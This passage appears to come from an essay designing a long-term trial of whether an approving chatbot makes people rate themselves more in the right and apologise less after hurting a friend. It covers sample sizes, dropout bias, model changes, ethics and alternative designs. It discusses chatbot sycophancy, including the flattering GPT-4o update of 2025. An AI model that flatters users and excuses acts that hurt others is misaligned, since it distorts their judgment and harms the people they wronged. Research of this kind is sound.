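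| Dissonance | They rate it more right, feel less guilty and apologise less | Ratings stay the same or fall, and apologies are fuller | Little change | The affirming chatbot has most effect on people who felt guiltiest |
| Licensing | Little change, since it praises the act and not the person | Ratings stay the same, but people apologise less | No change | People are less generous or honest in unrelated matters |
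| Verdict as information | They rate it more right and apologise less | They rate it less right and apologise more | Little change unless people read it as approval | The affirming chatbot has most effect on people who were unsure |

The questioning chatbot provides the clearest test of licensing, the only explanation that predicts speaking well of Maya will make her less likely to apologise. The dissonance explanation predicts she will be more likely to apologise, but this prediction comes from Schumann's experiments on self-affirmation, not from Festinger's original theory.

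Dissonance and verdict-as-information are harder to tell apart, because both predict that the affirming chatbot will raise ratings and reduce apologies. Maya should therefore rate her guilt and certainty separately at the start. But the people who feel guiltiest may also be the least certain, in which case the ratings won't distinguish the two explanations. A better test, as for the Stanford experiments, would be to tell a random half of each chatbot group beforehand that their chatbot responds the same way to everyone.

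More than one explanation could be right. The researchers should file their predictions before anyone sees the data, and they could also ask outside experts for forecasts, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, to see how surprising the results are.

### From the same evening to six months

| When | What researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Same day, before and after the conversation | Ratings of the act, certainty, guilt and repair intention |
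| One week | Whether and when Maya contacted Tom, what she wrote, and whom else she consulted |
| One month | The ratings again, Tom's report, and tasks that measure generosity and honesty |
| Three months | The ratings, any later repair, and whether they are in touch |
| Six months | The ratings, and whether the friendship has survived |
| The next new quarrel | Ratings and repair, without the study's chatbot |

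Other kinds of influence have faded within days or over months, so a single follow-up could easily miss the effect. Researchers also need to record the date of any apology. If the AI's approval only delays apologies, the groups would differ at one week and match at one month, even though an apology that came three weeks late might have done the person harmed less good.

Maya's next new quarrel would test for spillover. The app would keep her from using the study's chatbot for that quarrel and ask whether she had consulted another one. She would write an account and rate her conduct as before. If using the affirming chatbot had made her more inclined to excuse herself, she should judge herself more favourably again, even though nobody had approved of what she did this time.

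Some participants won't have another quarrel within six months, and the chatbot could affect who does. If the chatbot's approval made people careless with their friends, it might cause extra quarrels, including minor ones that lowered the average seriousness. Researchers should therefore also compare how many people in each group had a new quarrel, and ask everyone to judge the same imagined quarrel at six months.

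Participants may return to the chatbot every few days, so a difference between groups at three months could come from the first conversation or from a recent one. To separate these effects, researchers would end access after a week for a random half of each chatbot group and let the other half continue for three months. Suppose that among people who continued, the affirming group rated themselves 0.5 points more in the right than the neutral group did, while among those who stopped, the difference was 0.2 points. Then 0.2 points of the effect would have lasted without further conversations, and continued use would account for the other 0.3.

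Kirk and colleagues came close to this design with a four-week trial of repeated conversations and a separate study in which people had one session and returned a month later. Repeated conversations with a relationship-seeking AI increased people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale, while a single session had no detectable effect a month later. But people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies. The repeated group also answered immediately after its last conversation rather than a month later, so the comparison can't separate the effects of repeated use from those of recent use.

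Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI, and their results show why it's worth measuring outcomes again after a treatment ends. Two weeks after the trial, when everyone was free to use AI again, the group that had gone without it for longer was still less lonely (by 0.16 standard deviations). People in this group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, though these differences hadn't been significant when the trial ended. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the later survey, so the lasting effect is less certain than the original one.

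### How many people it would take

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two equal groups, the formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Approval's effect on actual apologies was roughly estimated at a d of 0.14, or 44 people in 100 apologising instead of 50. That gives 15.7 / 0.0196, or about 800 people per group. If 16% drop out, as in the three-week trial of an affirming chatbot, each group must start with about 950. Four groups would need about 3,800 people who are in the middle of a quarrel.

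The trial would need many more sign-ups than participants, because only people who have a qualifying quarrel during the recruitment period can take part. If only half of those who sign up have one, researchers would need about 7,600 sign-ups.

The number of participants a trial needs depends on when researchers assign them to groups. If researchers wait until someone reports a quarrel, 950 people per group are enough. If they assign people at sign-up and include everyone in the analysis, half the participants have nothing to apologise for, so the average effect falls from 0.14 to 0.07 and the trial needs four times as many people. Leaving out people who never quarrelled would avoid this dilution, but it could bias the comparison if the chatbot had influenced who reported a quarrel.

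| Situation | d | Needed at the end, per group | Needed at the start, per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment once a quarrel has begun | 0.14 | 800 | 950 |
| The same, correcting for three comparisons | 0.14 | 1,070 | 1,270 |
| 40% of the comparison group get the same approval elsewhere | 0.084 | 2,230 | 2,650 |
| Assignment at sign-up, and half never quarrel | 0.07 | 3,200 | 3,810 |

The estimate of 0.14 may also be too high for some comparisons. It comes from a Stanford experiment that compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, so it applies best to the comparison between the affirming and questioning chatbots. Even that difference may be smaller than 0.14, because the questioning chatbot is gentler than Stanford's disapproving one. If half of the original difference came from criticism, approval would differ from a neutral chatbot by only 0.07, and that comparison too would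 need 3,200 people per group. The researchers should name affirming versus questioning as their main comparison and treat the others as less certain.

Ratings taken before the conversation can reduce the number of participants needed. If people's initial leaning has a correlation of 0.5 with whether they later apologise, adjusting for it removes a quarter of the unexplained variation, so the trial would need 600 people per group instead of 800.

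A trial with 800 people per group could easily detect an effect on judgment after a month. If the effect on feeling right fell from d = 0.63 to 0.25 by then, 250 people per group would be enough. If it fell to about 0.09 by six months, the trial would need more than 1,600 people per group to detect it reliably.

The test of early stopping is even weaker. With 400 people in each half-group, it could reliably detect a difference between the two gaps only if that difference was at least about 0.28 standard deviations. That is about 0.46 points if ratings vary as much as they did in the live chat, so the trial would probably miss a difference of 0.3 points.

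### Two four-week trials as models

In their repeated-session trial, Kirk and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday. On a 100-point scale, the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. A single-session trial would have missed most of this change.

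People also responded best to a moderately warm version, finding the warmest less engaging and becoming less attached to it. Approval might work similarly, since Maya may believe a chatbot that calls her lapse understandable but distrust one that calls her a wonderful friend. If researchers tested only extreme approval and found no effect, they might wrongly conclude that milder approval was harmless. A pilot study could test several levels of approval to find the most believable.

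Kirk and colleagues also used an inexpensive measure of behaviour. At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% chose to stay. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas with the AI each week and decided how much of a £5 bonus to give to charity. Those results, which the researchers plan to publish separately, may be the closest existing evidence on whether weeks of conversation change people's moral choices.

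*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of similar length run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants used a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each had one of three types of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, practical or no set topic), which made nine groups of about 109 people by the end. A comparison between two groups could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.38 or larger. Pooling the topics gives about 327 people for each type of chatbot and lowers this threshold to about 0.22, which is still larger than the effect expected on apologies. Our trial should therefore have few groups.

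By the end of that trial, participants were on average less lonely but also socialised less. Everyone had a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had contributed to either change. Phang and colleagues say that if they ran the trial again, they would add a group without AI. They would also control personalisation, for example by requiring everyone to customise their chatbot or forbidding it.

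Some of their comparisons adjust for how long people used the chatbot. This can mislead because the type of chatbot may affect how long people use it. If the chatbot's approval brings Maya back every evening, the extra conversations are part of the effect of that approval, and adjusting for them would remove that part.

### People who drop out, and chatbots that change

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, 981 of the 2,539 people recruited (39%) completed the study. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 1,820 of 2,028 (90%) did. Kirk and colleagues asked for conversations only on weekdays, allowed one missed session a week and paid a bonus for each completed week, all of which probably helped keep people in the trial.

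A comparison can be biased even when dropout is similar in every group. Suppose the affirming chatbot has no effect and half the people in every group apologise. In the neutral group, 84% stay to the end whether they apologised or not. In the affirming group, 92% of those who didn't apologise stay, but only 76% of those who did, perhaps because some who apologised no longer want to discuss the quarrel. Overall, 84% stay in both groups, but the apology rate among those who remain is 50% in the neutral group and 45% in the affirming group. This gap comes entirely from who left, but researchers could mistake it for the effect they were hoping to detect.

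Statistical methods can correct for the bias from dropout only if the recorded answers predict who leaves. Cautious researchers would also calculate the result if every missing person in one group had apologised and no missing person in the other had. With 16% missing from each group, that could move the difference by 16 percentage points in either direction, far more than the expected effect of six points. Reaching people who leave is therefore worth the money. Researchers could text them a single question about whether they have apologised, and pay them for answering even if they never open the chatbot again.

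The chatbot may also change during the trial. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) lists changes to ChatGPT in 2025, including the flattering update in April, the arrival of GPT-5 in August, the return of GPT-4o for paying users after complaints, and an announcement in October of more adjustable personalities. A six-month trial on the public website that began in mid-April would have run through all of these.

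Researchers can avoid this by keeping one version of an open model on their own computers, though it may be out of date by the time they publish. Even then, the trial can be disrupted. During the seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), the researchers had to retrain one of their models and temporarily lost access to the food diaries it relied on. A trial should enrol people into all groups at the same pace, so that any change affects the groups equally, and give each chatbot the same test quarrels every week to check whether its behaviour has changed.

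Participants can also use other chatbots. Someone in the no-chatbot group may ask ChatGPT about a quarrel and hear that they did nothing wrong. During a two-week ban on AI use, Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Even with an $80 bonus at stake, only 81% of those who finished the two weeks had fully complied.

It makes more sense to let participants use any chatbot they like, and ask them to share any conversation about the quarrel, than to ban chatbots for six months. A ban that long would be unrealistic and would make the no-chatbot group unlike ordinary life. Participants' own estimates of their chatbot use may not be accurate enough. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people in the longer-ban group reported using AI less than the others did, but the difference wasn't significant among those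 who shared their usage records. Participants who consulted another chatbot should stay in their assigned group for the main analysis, because excluding them would remove the people who most wanted advice.

### Approving of an act that hurt someone

A trial that assigns a participant an affirming chatbot might lead them to lose a friend. It might also keep someone the participant has harmed from getting an apology, and that person may never have agreed to take part. Researchers can justify these risks only if they limit them.

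The researchers should exclude quarrels that involve violence, abuse, a crime or a child at risk, as well as people in crisis and cases where delay could do serious damage, such as a lie that is about to get someone fired. The affirming chatbot could call Maya's act understandable and acceptable, but it should never advise her against apologising or disparage Tom. If it were no more approving than ordinary chatbots, the trial would expose her to little that she couldn't get at home, though the researchers would still be responsible for exposing her to it.

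The questioning chatbot could also harm people who already blame themselves too much. Kirk and colleagues found that 15.8% of people felt more negative towards the coldest version of their AI after saying goodbye to it, compared with about 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. They gave participants a button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, sent weekly information about the topics discussed, and explained the study fully at the end. Participants used the button only to report technical problems. This is reassuring, but the button wouldn't reveal harm to a friend who wasn't in the conversation.

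The hardest decision is when to tell Maya that the chatbot would have approved of her whatever she had said. Telling her straight away, as the Stanford researchers did with their participants, would protect her but could distort the six-month measurement. If she isn't told until the six months are over, she might have lost Tom for good by then.

A reasonable compromise would be to base the timing of the explanation on how serious the quarrel was. On the first day, judges who didn't know which group Maya was in would read her account. If they thought she owed someone serious amends, or couldn't tell, the researchers would explain the chatbot's role within a week. If they thought the matter was minor, the researchers could wait until the end. The trial would then show how long the effects of uncorrected approval last in minor quarrels but not in serious ones, which is a real loss.

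Researchers should tell participants at the start that the chatbots differ and may be wrong about a participant's situation. If people treat the chatbot's verdict as information, this warning will weaken the effect somewhat, but they can't give informed consent without it. An independent board should also compare the groups during the trial and be able to stop it if the affirming group is losing noticeably more friendships.

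### Other designs

Some other designs need fewer people or avoid assigning approval, but each has a serious weakness.

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising each conversation | Needs few people to measure same-day effects | Earlier approval carries over into later conversations |
| Encouraging people to change their settings | Gives nobody more approval than usual | Most people may ignore the encouragement |
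| Following heavy users without assignment | Covers real use over long periods | Can't separate the chatbot's effect from people's circumstances |
| Comparing before and after a model update | Can include very large numbers of people | Many other things change at the same time |

Researchers sometimes reassign participants to a treatment after each session or each day. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), psychotherapy students practised with a simulated client, and after each session the system randomly assigned them one of four review activities, regardless of what they had done before. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a 30-day study that reassigned people daily to one of five ways of producing a motivational message.

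This design needs far fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. Suppose each person has 12 conversations about different matters, half with an affirming chatbot and half with a neutral one, and ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a d of 0.14 would then take about 67 people, compared with 1,600 split between two separate groups. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) provides a method for calculating the sample size when there are several treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone sent a message that day.

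But few people have 12 quarrels in a month. If Maya discussed the same quarrel each time, she would remember Monday's approval when the chatbot questioned her on Tuesday. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) describes a method for estimating long-term effects from trials of this kind. The method could help estimate the effect of one extra approving conversation, but not the effect of months of approval from a chatbot.

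Alternatively, researchers could encourage a random half of existing users to choose a more critical personality in their chatbot's settings, then compare everyone who got the encouragement with everyone who didn't. This is ethically simpler because it only reduces the chatbot's approval of users. But if the encouragement led 30% of people to change the setting, an effect of 0.14 would shrink to 0.042 across the whole group, and the trial would need about 8,900 people in each half. The encouragement might also prompt people to reflect on their behaviour even if they didn't change the setting.

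Researchers can follow heavy users without intervening. Phang and colleagues tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and found that a small group had increasingly emotional conversations. They couldn't tell whether the AI or events in these people's lives had caused this. A study of quarrels would have the same problem, because someone who often falls out with friends may consult a chatbot more and apologise less, even if its replies don't affect whether they apologise.

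Participants also drop out of long studies. Zhang and colleagues could resurvey only a minority of their companion-chatbot users after a year. Of those, about a quarter had stopped using the service, and the heaviest users at the start were the most likely to have continued. Any comparison between people who continued and people who quit would therefore be between groups that differed from the beginning.

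A sudden change to a popular chatbot may provide a ready-made experiment if it lasts long enough. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to test whether the mood and topics of an online community for people with AI partners shifted afterwards. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was too short-lived for this, though it seems even better suited to a study of approval. According to OpenAI, the rollout began on a Thursday and finished on the Friday. The company changed the chatbot's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a withdrawal that took about a day. Users had the full version for only two or three days. Besides the flattery, the update included changes to memory and more recent information.

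Nearly everyone got the update at about the same time, so researchers could compare users only with their own earlier behavior. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) shows how unreliable such a comparison can be. The analysis estimated the effect of ChatGPT's launch on posts in online communities, then repeated the calculation for 66 dates with no launch. On one measure, all 66 estimates were negative, and the estimate for the real launch was no different from the rest. Posting had already been drifting in that direction, so a researcher who checked only the launch date could have wrongly attributed the change to ChatGPT.

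OpenAI had a better opportunity before the April launch, when it tried the update on a small number of users while others kept the old version. The company looked at ratings, preferences and usage, and the results seemed good. If it had assigned users at random and asked them a month later whether they had made up with anyone they had hurt, it could have learned far more about the effects of approval. It would have needed their permission first. Phang and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and choose whether to join.
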